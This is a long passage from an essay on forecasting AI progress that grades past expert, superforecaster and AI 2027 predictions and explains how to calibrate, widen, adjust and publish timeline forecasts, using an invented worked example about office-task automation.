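The longest-running good test of AI forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

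| Question | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were surprised, but the superforecasters were more surprised than the experts. Their average logarithmic score on these questions was 2.6, against 1.6 for the experts, where a higher score is worse. If the four outcomes were independent, they would be 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. The evidence in the experts' favor is weaker than that, because language models were improving at everything and so the outcomes were not independent.

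The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but not on climate technology, where they again expected faster progress than the superforecasters and were wrong. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters predicted $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Across questions in the experts' own fields, the two groups were about equally accurate. Perhaps the experts expect more from their own technologies, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI.

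Individual forecasters in either group also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual but didn't beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, a forecaster who departs from a trend line needs a good reason.

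Later forecasts of mathematics scores were also too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) graded the forecasts he had made as a member of the LEAP expert panel, alongside those of other groups. In August 2025 he predicted that the best AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

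Part of that rise may come from a change in the test. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and an AI that solves a problem gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. But the corrections came too late to explain the 40% score in 2025, which had already beaten Todd's forecast for a year later.

Forecasts about coding proved too low even sooner. In a LEAP survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the survey results came out.

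One reader of that article pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than earlier models had solved between them. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%. Todd gives a still higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole miss.

In LEAP's eighth survey, held in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted what the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

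To grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of December, the horizon would have to double every seven months, slightly slower than METR's long-run trend. At METR's faster rate since 2024, one doubling every 109 days, it would reach 7.6 hours. METR's rates are for the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon would have to grow much more slowly for the panel's medians to match the recent trend. The panellists seem to have expected progress to slow to its earlier pace.

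The largest error concerned research mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054, some 29 years away. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November.

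A median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree, however. Sarma and colleagues note that in a 2025 LEAP survey, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. He had thought that solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, might not lead so quickly to original discoveries.

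### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra's errors are useful because she wrote down percentiles, graded her own forecasts and then explained her changes. Her January forecasts, published on her blog Planned Obsolescence, included median estimates of what several measures would be at the end of 2026.

| Measure | January 2026 | Forecast for December | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 4.8 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours in February |
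| ECI | 154 | 169 | 174 in November |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $100 billion in July, without xAI |

The ECI forecast was five points too low, which is about four months of progress at the usual rate. The forecaster also thought, with about 80% confidence, that by December AI would still be unable to write a paper from scratch that was fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. That forecast looks wrong given the autumn's proofs.

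By March she had raised her time-horizon forecast from 24 hours to over 100. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she puts less weight on Claude Opus 4.6's noisy 12-hour time-horizon estimate than on its results on METR's longest software tasks. Of the 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She also suspects that very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks. If so, an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might keep making progress on a project of any length by dividing it up, and the time horizon would grow much faster than before.

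The correction was very large compared with her stated uncertainty. Her January forecast had an 80th percentile of 40 hours. If it followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it gave only about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours, yet within two months her central expectation was above 100 hours. Either her January range was far too narrow, or she overreacted to one model in March.

### Why the forecasts were too slow

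Todd attributes his own forecasting errors to two mistakes. The first was averaging two trends. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to the old rate, so he often forecast something halfway between. For example, METR's old and new rates are 3.6-fold and 10-fold a year, and their midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 6-fold. If the new rate continues, the midpoint forecast is too low by a factor of 1.7 after one year and 2.8 after two.

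But splitting the difference between continued progress and a slowdown was reasonable given the uncertainty, and the same forecasts would have been too high if progress had slowed. A better forecast would have used a range wide enough to cover both possibilities instead of placing most of its probability in the middle, where neither trend led.

The second was plainly an error. Todd hadn't fully understood that when a score grows on a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who thinks in percentage points would expect two more points every six months, reaching 12% two years later. If the odds of solving a problem instead double every six months, the score would reach 40% in that time. The mistake is easy to make when scores are low, which is also when a new benchmark most interests forecasters.

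Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were better. Neither mistake explains why the AI researchers' median forecast for a famous mathematics problem was 2054. They were judging how hard a kind of work was, with no trend to misread, and people can't easily tell how far an AI is from doing something it has never done.

### Forecasts that were too fast

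Todd found that superforecasters and the public predicted the slowest progress, AI experts predicted somewhat faster progress, and company leaders mostly predicted progress that was too fast. In his view, the leaders were only a little too fast, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. That error is small in months, but it means progress took up to three times as long as they predicted. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, something a leader expected in two years could take six.

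A less forgiving tally comes from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September, it had settled five prominent predictions, and only the Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four misses were that AI would:

- make radiologists obsolete
- write 90% of code by 2025
- be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- join the workforce as agents in 2025

The site picks the most prominent predictions, so their 20% success rate doesn't represent AI forecasts in general. A prediction that misses its date can also still be right about where AI is heading. Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's own code by the autumn of 2026.

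More careful forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. Ryan Greenblatt thought the 50% time horizon could plausibly reach eight hours by August 2025, but it was a little over two hours then. In a survey by the forecasting group Sage, respondents overestimated some end-of-2025 scores and underestimated others. The SWE-bench Verified figures come from Lifland and Kokotajlo, and the rest come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

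| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 81% |

FrontierMath scores may have been easier to predict than they look. OpenAI's o3 raised the record from 2% to 24% shortly after Cotra answered the survey, so anyone who answered later could start from the higher figure.

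Older records don't show a steady bias either. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed those predictions about six years later and judged them "just right" overall. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

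Most forecasters expected little effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd agrees they were right. But superforecasters underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. AI companies can sell a great deal to customers who are still experimenting, long before those customers reorganise their work enough to change national statistics.

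### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the best-documented forecast of fast AI progress, because its authors gave dates for many measurable events and later graded their predictions. For each one, they calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means that progress is on schedule. If progress that takes nine months in the scenario actually takes 12, the pace is 0.75.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI progress had moved at about 65% of the pace predicted in their AI 2027 scenario, though results varied widely between predictions. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as predicted. The scenario predicted that the best AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%.

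The choice of average also matters. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The result for the 80% time horizon depends on the version of the forecast. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

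By August, the AI Futures Project put the range at 70–90%. It had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had risen more slowly than predicted, so part of the improvement may come from the change of sample. The project was grading its own scenario, which requires many such choices. It explained them openly, but an outsider might have chosen differently.

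*AI 2027* described the path its authors thought most likely, and their median forecasts were later, so a pace below 1 doesn't show that their forecasts were too fast either. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts available, even though AI progressed more slowly than it described.

The pace also varies. In *AI 2027*, getting from full coding automation to superintelligence takes a single year. Extending the February figure in a straight line would have made that period run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's work at Anthropic that AI was speeding up its own development by an amount that *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later, which put progress ahead of the scenario on that measure, nine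 months after it had been behind.

### Whether short-run accuracy says much about distant milestones

The Forecasting Research Institute used its 2022 tournament to test whether people who did well on the early questions held different views about catastrophes by 2100. It found correlations close to zero for every risk it examined, so accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. This is limited evidence because only 38 questions had resolved, and many of them had little to do with the long-run risks. More will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and subject experts gave it 9%.

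A one-year benchmark forecast mostly tests whether someone has the current rate of progress right. A forecast of AI that matches top experts at everything also depends on steps that no benchmark has reached. Tadepalli makes this point about the November forecasts, which relied heavily on faster progress at Anthropic. He argues that this progress is evidence about automating AI research, but not about whether superhuman researchers could quickly master fields where data are hard to collect. Someone who expected a barrier in those fields therefore has no reason to change their mind.

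Short-run accuracy is still some evidence of long-run accuracy. Almost every long-run forecast uses the current rate of progress, and a person who keeps getting that rate wrong will get the date wrong too. Short-run accuracy should count for more when the milestone is close and resembles the tests that were forecast. A record of forecasting coding benchmarks is fairly relevant to predicting the Automated Coder, less relevant to predicting LEAP's AGI, and barely relevant to predicting the effects of AI on GDP.

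LEAP's panellists seem to have treated their own surprises this way. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their average estimate of AI's importance by 2040 from 7.5 to 7.9 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. The experts' average rose by half as much, to about 8.1. These changes are modest, given that AI reached some benchmark results years earlier than the panellists had forecast.

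### Whether to correct for past slowness

The case for moving the next forecast earlier is that past forecasters have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. The error recurred across different groups, tests and years, even after people knew about it. Cotra made her forecasts for 2026 after a decade in which AI had often surprised people, and she still expected progress to be slower than it was.

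But her record also shows that correcting for past errors can make new forecasts worse. In December 2024 she overestimated the next year's scores on almost every benchmark in Sage's survey except FrontierMath. Correcting for that in January 2026 would have lowered her new forecasts, which were already too low. Her largest error for 2025 was about revenue, which she expected to rise from $4.5 billion to $17 billion. It reached $30.5 billion. The size of that error is uncertain, because a friend of hers thought the starting figure should have been $6.4 billion, and applying the same growth to that would have given a forecast of $24 billion.

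Forecasts look slower than they are when only settled cases are counted, because milestones that arrive early settle first. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated milestones a 10% chance of arriving within a year and a 50% chance within four, about ten will have arrived after a year. All ten will be earlier than her median, and none of the others can yet be late. Anyone who looked only at those ten would conclude that she always predicts too late. Forecasts of record scores have a similar problem because a record can only rise. A forecast for December can prove too low as early as May, but it can't be shown to be too high until December.

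Several of the cases in Todd's comparison are of this kind, including the forecasts of time horizon and revenue for the end of 2026. The tournament and the Sage survey are fairer tests because their forecasts were for fixed dates that have passed. Forecasters in the tournament clearly underestimated the speed of AI progress. The survey results were mixed, but underestimates were more common.

A forecaster may also have already corrected for her old forecasts being too slow. Replacing a seven-month doubling time with a five-month one responds to those errors, so moving the date earlier as well would count them twice. She should check how her current method would have done in the past, rather than how her old forecasts did.

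A partial correction allows for how little the record contains. Let *b* be the average error on a logarithmic scale, *s* how much the errors vary, *k* the number of separate causes behind them, and *v* the size of lasting bias that seemed plausible before looking. The correction is then

*b* × *v*² / (*v*² + *s*²/*k*).

The correction is small when the errors have only a few separate causes, because most of the average error could then be luck, and it approaches the full average error as the number of causes grows.

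### The correction in the worked example

The forecaster with the 500 office tasks has made 20 forecasts about AI over the past three years, each with an 80% interval. As before, her numbers are invented. Thirteen intervals contained the outcome, and in six of the seven misses AI progressed faster than she had allowed for. If the questions were unrelated, calibrated intervals would contain 13 or fewer of the 20 outcomes about 9% of the time.

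She finds that AI progressed 1.3 times as fast on average as her medians implied, so *b* is the natural logarithm of 1.3, or 0.26. Her errors vary by about 0.5, and before looking she would have thought a lasting bias of 0.15 plausible. Her errors on the 20 questions seem to have about five separate causes, since most of her forecasts on coding and mathematics went wrong together after the same few models came out.

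| How she treats the record | Correction | Median |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 43 months |
| Five separate causes | 1.08 times faster | 40 months |
| Twenty separate causes | 1.18 times faster | 36 months |
| Full correction | 1.3 times faster | 33 months |

She chooses five causes, but even five may count some errors twice, because several of her old forecasts used the seven-month doubling time that she has since dropped. Her forecast from task coverage relies on a single year's gain, and she has no record to show whether that method tends to predict dates that are too early or too late.

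Dividing the whole forecast by 1.08 moves her median from July 2030 to April 2030 and her 80% interval to 21 to 88 months, or September 2028 to April 2034. The correction changes the speed she expects but not the interval's relative width. However, seven of her 20 past intervals missed the outcome, which suggests that her intervals have been too narrow.

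## Setting and stating the uncertainty

Most people do worse than seven misses in 20 intervals. Psychologists have been asking people for ranges since the 1960s, and the ranges are usually much too narrow. A forecaster who takes her interval from a model has another reason to widen it, because the interval doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong.

### How often stated ranges contain the truth

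In Alpert and Raiffa's classic 1969 study, *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, people gave a 25th and a 75th percentile for quantities they didn't know. Half the true values should have fallen between the two, but only about a third did, according to a passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). Alpert and Raiffa added that telling everyone to widen their ranges wouldn't be enough, because the error varied so much between people and between questions.

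People's 90% intervals typically contain the truth about half the time, and expertise doesn't fix this. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked computing professionals and students at a Californian university about both the computing industry and the university, and found that experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' intervals were closer to the truth but also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. AI researchers may well know more than other people about when a milestone will arrive, but that is no reason to expect their 80% intervals to contain the true date 80% of the time.

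How the question is asked makes more difference. The table shows how often 80% intervals contained the truth under three methods. The last column is a rough calculation of how much wider the intervals should have been, assuming errors follow a bell curve.

| Method | Intervals containing the truth | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|
| One question asking for the whole interval | 39% | 2.5 times |
| A separate question for each end | 57% | 1.6 times |
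| Low figure, high figure and best guess, then a confidence rating | 68% | 1.3 times |

The first two results come from one study, described in an essay written with the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern. The two methods should give the same interval, since someone who is 90% sure the truth is above one number and 90% sure it is below another is 80% sure it lies between them. The gap of 18 percentage points suggests that part of the overconfidence comes from how the question is asked rather than from what people believe, but a reader of the forecast sees only the interval.

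The third result comes from a different study, quoted in *How To Survey Confidence*, so it isn't strictly comparable. In that study, experts first chose realistic limits and then said how confident they were in them. This order probably helps because people are better at judging a range than producing one. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave 90% intervals and later estimated that only about half of such intervals would contain the truth. A forecaster can apply this by returning to her interval the next day and estimating how often intervals like it would contain the truth.

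Another method is to divide all possible values into ranges and give each a probability, so that the total is 100%. In a dissertation on the method, Haran found that intervals built from such answers contained the truth significantly more often than 90% intervals people stated directly. For an AI milestone, the ranges could be single years up to 2030, five-year periods up to 2040, and "later or never". The last range is the most useful, because a forecaster who is thinking of a date can easily forget that possibility.

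In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (2023), Soll, Palley and colleagues looked for the cause of the narrow ranges. They recall that Alpert and Raiffa begged their subjects to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (a fractile is a percentile) and admit what they didn't know. But the subjects may have known that they were unsure. In one experiment, people guessed which of five ranges of commuting time was the most common in an American city, then estimated the chance that a randomly chosen worker would be in it. Similar questions covered incomes, ages, house prices, education and temperatures. A second group estimated what share of cases fell in the most common range, whichever range that was.

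| Question | Average answer | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random case is in the range you chose | 41% | 28% |
| Share of cases in the most common range | 42% | 41% |

People had a good idea of how much the world varies, but they didn't allow for the chance that they had picked the wrong range, which should have made their first answer much lower than their second. Asking them how sure they were of their choice made no difference on average. Those who were unsure lowered their estimates, but those who felt confident raised theirs, although no amount of confidence can justify an answer above the share in the most common range.

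### What a simulation's interval leaves out

A forecasting model can produce an interval that is too narrow. A typical simulation draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates the arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times to produce an 80% interval. The equations stay the same in every run, as does any input that the modeller has fixed at one value, so doubts about them don't widen the interval.

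The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 is a good example because an outsider, the blogger and computational physicist titotal, published a long critique of it that June. The AI Futures Project replied in December with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extended the trend in METR's time horizon until the horizon reached the length such an AI would need.

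The simulation gave a 45% weight to accelerating growth, in which each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. In the median case the first doubling took 4.5 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, even before allowing for AI speeding up research. titotal noticed that this limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon. An AI that could manage only tasks of a few nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that started at 15 minutes.

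In reply, the AI Futures Project argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since the pace depends on how capable AI already is. That seems right, but a bigger problem is that the model used the same 10% in every accelerating run. At 5%, the limit would have been 90 months, and at 15% it would have been 30. The model's interval did not account for this five-year difference, even though the group's own illustrative graph used 15%.

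The data couldn't show which curve was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable numbers, and could hardly tell the fits apart. Yet by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data. It still defended an accelerating curve on theoretical grounds, and said it should have given that Option more than 45% probability. Lifland estimated from his own experience how much easier successive doublings become, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. He got 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and 30% between weeks and years.

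An interval also can't cover mistakes in the code, because they affect every run. In the model, AI was already multiplying the speed of AI research by about 1.1, and a superhuman coder would multiply it by 8.5 in Lifland's median case. For the halfway point in progress towards that coder, the program used the geometric mean of the two multipliers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add one, which gives 1.87. titotal found the error by running the model backwards. For earlier years it gave multipliers below one, which would mean that AI tools had once made research slower than having no AI at all. Fixing this error alone made the median forecast date nine months later.

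The group made corrections prompted by titotal and another reader, Peter Johnson, and a few small ones of its own. Together, these moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Without any news about AI, the median wait from the model's publication had roughly doubled, from 28 months to 55.

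Lifland had allowed for something like this. In April 2025 his median was 2030, well after the dates from the two versions of the model, August 2027 and December 2028. The AI Futures Project explains that he had put some weight on the model being flawed or incomplete. The corrected date, November 2029, was close to his median. This was partly luck, but it is a good argument for making such an adjustment. In July he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections, even though he had already allowed for errors. That makes sense if a corrected model can still contain undiscovered mistakes.

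### Allowing for a wrong model

Lifland allowed for error by moving his median. A forecaster can also keep her median where it is and add other possibilities to the forecast. She starts by listing reasons why the milestone might come much later than her model implies, and reasons why it might come much earlier. Writing both lists matters because most people find one easier than the other.

On the slow side, developers could run short of good training data, especially for work that leaves few written records. The milestone could depend on a few essential tasks that AI learns much later than the rest. Computing power could also grow more slowly, if investors lose patience or power stations take too long to build. The main reason on the fast side is that AI could speed up AI research by more than the recent trend includes. Each item needs a probability that it is true and serious enough to make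 the model's dates badly wrong, and a distribution for the arrival date if it is. The complete forecast is then

*F*(*t*) = *w*₁ × *F*₁(*t*) + *w*₂ × *F*₂(*t*) + *w*₃ × *F*₃(*t*),

where *F*₁ is the model's chance of arrival within *t* months, *F*₂ and *F*₃ are the chances in the slow and fast cases, and the weights add up to one. This is a linear pool, and here it is the correct rule, because the three cases are alternatives and only one of them can be true.

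The forecaster should leave out anything already in the model. If the range for her doubling time includes some acceleration, her fast case should cover only acceleration beyond that range. She should also leave out whatever her conditions exclude. If she assumes no deliberate slowdown, for example, she can count a chip shortage, but not a treaty, as a reason for delay.

The weights are guesses. A model that only its maker has checked warrants a larger allowance for undiscovered mistakes than one that critics have examined for a year. By August 2026, Lifland was allowing less for such mistakes because his group had tested its newer model better. Even so, giving the alternatives a combined 2% implies that a new model of an unprecedented event is almost certainly sound, which is hard to believe given the history of the *AI 2027* model.

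The forecaster with the 500 office tasks draws up her lists, again with invented numbers. She gives 5% to a serious shortage of training data and 4% to much slower growth in computing power. Essential tasks threaten her milestone less than they threaten most milestones, since AI can fail at 25 tasks and still reach it. But more than 25 tasks might depend on one skill that AI fails to learn, and coverage would then level off below 95%. She gives this 6%, so the slow case has 15% in total. She also gives 15% to the fast case, nearly all of it for AI speeding up its own development. She gives the slow case no more than the fast one because past forecasts of AI capability have more often been too slow than too fast.

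Both cases use lognormal distributions. The slow case has a median of 180 months and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale, which gives an 80% interval of roughly 5 to 42 years. To check that she believes this median, she works out the pace it implies. If coverage rose in a straight line from 40% to 95% in 180 months, it would gain less than four points a year, compared with 15 in the past year. The fast case has a median of 18 months and a standard deviation of 0.4, which gives an 80% interval of 11 to 30 months. To reach her threshold of 1,000 hours in 18 months, the time horizon would have to double about every two and a half months.

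She gives the remaining 70% to the linear pool of her threshold and coverage routes. She uses the original pool, which has a median of 43 months, without the correction that lowered it to 40. That correction was based on a record of AI progressing faster than she expected, and the fast case now accounts for that. The choice matters little, since keeping the correction would give a final median of 40 months and an interval of 17 to 151.

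| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool alone | 23 months | 43 months | 95 months |
| With slow and fast cases | 18 months | 43 months | 156 months |

The median stays at 43 months because the two cases have equal weight, and nearly all of the fast case falls before that point and nearly all of the slow case after it. If she moved five percentage points of weight from the fast case to the slow one, the median would rise to 47 months, and moving five points the other way would lower it to 39. The late end of the interval moves by five years and the early end by only five months, since there isn't much room between 23 months and today.

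As a rough check, she looks at her own record, in which 13 of 20 past 80% intervals contained the outcome, or 65%. By the same calculation as in the table of methods, those intervals should have been 1.4 times as wide. Widening the pool by that factor on a logarithmic scale gives 18 to 127 months. The early end is the same as before, and the late end is somewhat earlier. She keeps the previous late end because none of her past forecasts covered more than three years, so her record provides little evidence about how late things can be.

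### Whether such a wide range is any use

Her 80% interval now runs from mid-2028 to the end of 2039. A manager who asks when AI will be able to do routine office work, and hears "between one and a half and 13 years from now", may feel that she has told him nothing. Forecasters know this, and it tempts them to give intervals that are too narrow. Soll and colleagues mention research showing that people avoid very wide intervals, such as being 90% confident that a journey will take between three hours and five days, because they seem unhelpful.

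The objection fails because her distribution also gives the chance of arrival within any period that somebody is planning for. That chance is about 20% within two years, 66% within five and 86% within ten. An employer about to sign a two-year data entry contract can reasonably expect it to end before AI reaches the milestone, with a one in five chance of being wrong. A firm signing a ten-year lease on a large office should plan for AI reaching the milestone before the lease ends, which is a much stronger conclusion than the width of the interval suggests.

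These probabilities also depend less on her guesses than the ends of the interval do. The table shows the results for different weights on the slow and fast cases.

| Weight on each case | 80% interval | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 to 95 months | 12% | 72% | 95% |
| 10% | 20 to 128 months | 17% | 68% | 89% |
| 15% | 18 to 156 months | 20% | 66% | 86% |
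| 25% | 16 to 225 months | 25% | 63% | 80% |

Raising the weights from 10% to 25% adds eight years to the late end of the interval. It lowers the chance of arrival within five years by only five percentage points, so a planner with a five-year horizon doesn't need to settle how likely the slow case is. The chance of arrival within two years, however, doubles between the first row and the last, so someone whose decision depends on it should examine the reasons for the fast case closely.

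titotal drew a different conclusion from the uncertainty. On this view nobody should base life decisions on models with so little evidence behind them, and turning such beliefs into yearly forecasts only makes people more confident than they should be. It is better to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland agrees about the plans, but points out that people can't avoid the forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to pay the cost now for benefits over a whole career, and ignoring AGI amounts to assuming that it is far away. "Extreme uncertainty" doesn't settle the question either. If it means an equal chance of arrival in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance within ten years is 1%, and law school is safe. If it means giving some weight to what people at AI companies expect, the chance is far higher. Lifland has the better of this exchange, I would say,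 were it not that a precise-looking model can still persuade people who never read its caveats. That danger is real, and how the forecaster presents the forecast decides how bad it is.

### What to publish

A published forecast should contain everything a reader needs to use it and to score it later. The forecaster with the 500 office tasks would publish the following, though her numbers are invented for illustration.

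| Item | Her forecast |
|---|---|
| Definition | A public AI model can do 95% of 500 listed office tasks, at 80% reliability and for no more than a human would cost |
| Condition | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Percentiles (10th, 25th, 50th, 75th, 90th) | June 2028, March 2029, July 2030, April 2033, December 2039 |
| Chance by the end of 2028, 2031, 2036 and 2046 | 20%, 66%, 86%, 94% |
| Model output | Median July 2030, 80% interval November 2028 to November 2034 |
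| Reasons for the adjustment | 15% for a slow case and 15% for a fast case, with the causes of each |
| What would change the forecast | A new coverage test on the same tasks, and the time horizon's doubling time during 2027 |

Five percentiles are better than two because readers tend to treat the ends of an interval as limits. *Boundary effect*, a set of studies on how people judge range forecasts, starts from the hypothesis that people count any outcome outside the range as a wrong prediction, even when the forecaster has said that some outcomes should fall there. If AI reaches her milestone in 2041, many people will say she was wrong, although she gave a 10% chance to a date after 2039. The probability for 2046 shows them that her forecast extends beyond the interval.

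The model output should appear beside the adjusted forecast so that readers can see which part is judgement. The presentation of the *AI 2027* timelines model obscured this in two places. Its documentation showed a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning tasks, but the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of when AI would match the best human's score. titotal thought the text implied that the simulation used the fitted curve directly. The AI Futures Project replied that the text had mentioned the adjustment, though not clearly enough, and rewrote it. The group had also promoted a graph of future time horizons that looked like the model's output but was a separate, simplified curve containing a coding error. Its *Response* says that the group should have used a real run of the model or labelled the graph better. The group has since added a warning that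 the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

Omitting or hiding the percentiles can do more damage. *AI 2027* describes a single future in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing. By publication it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, so the year in the title was now only the most likely one. The first footnote, as quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, explained that the scenario "depicts something like our mode" and that the medians were somewhat later.

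When the AI Futures Project published a new model at the end of 2025, *Inc.* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". The group complained that *Inc.*, *The Guardian* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that it was once confident about 2027. Four newspapers also mistook the date on the new model's website for Kokotajlo's view, although the site used Lifland's inputs and said so in a corner of the page. The reporters could have read more carefully, but the group accepts that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs and added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. Few people remember a footnote as well as a title, so putting a median and an interval next to the scenario's title would have prevented most of the misreporting.

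A forecast should also appear with the exact question the forecasters answered. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked its LEAP panellists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute mistakenly reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

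An expected share of the votes can be very different from a probability. Suppose one panellist is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both give "rapid" an expected share of 23%, but the first sees almost no chance that most of the panel will choose it, while the second sees a 23% chance. Similarly, a candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning the election.

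The institute asked in this way because letting the panel decide guarantees an outcome, as with its question on AGI, so it can reward panellists for accurate answers. One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the results as probabilities, provided the text made clear that they referred to the best-matching scenario. After further criticism, the institute corrected the wording in December 2025. Readers who had seen only the original sentence could not have spotted the error, because the number looked like a probability.

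## Updating when new evidence arrives

The forecaster with the 500 office tasks has said in advance that she would revise her forecast based on a new coverage test on the same tasks or the time horizon's doubling time during 2027. When either result comes in, she can work out how much to revise the forecast with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, if she can judge how likely the result was in each of her three cases.

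### Likelihood ratios

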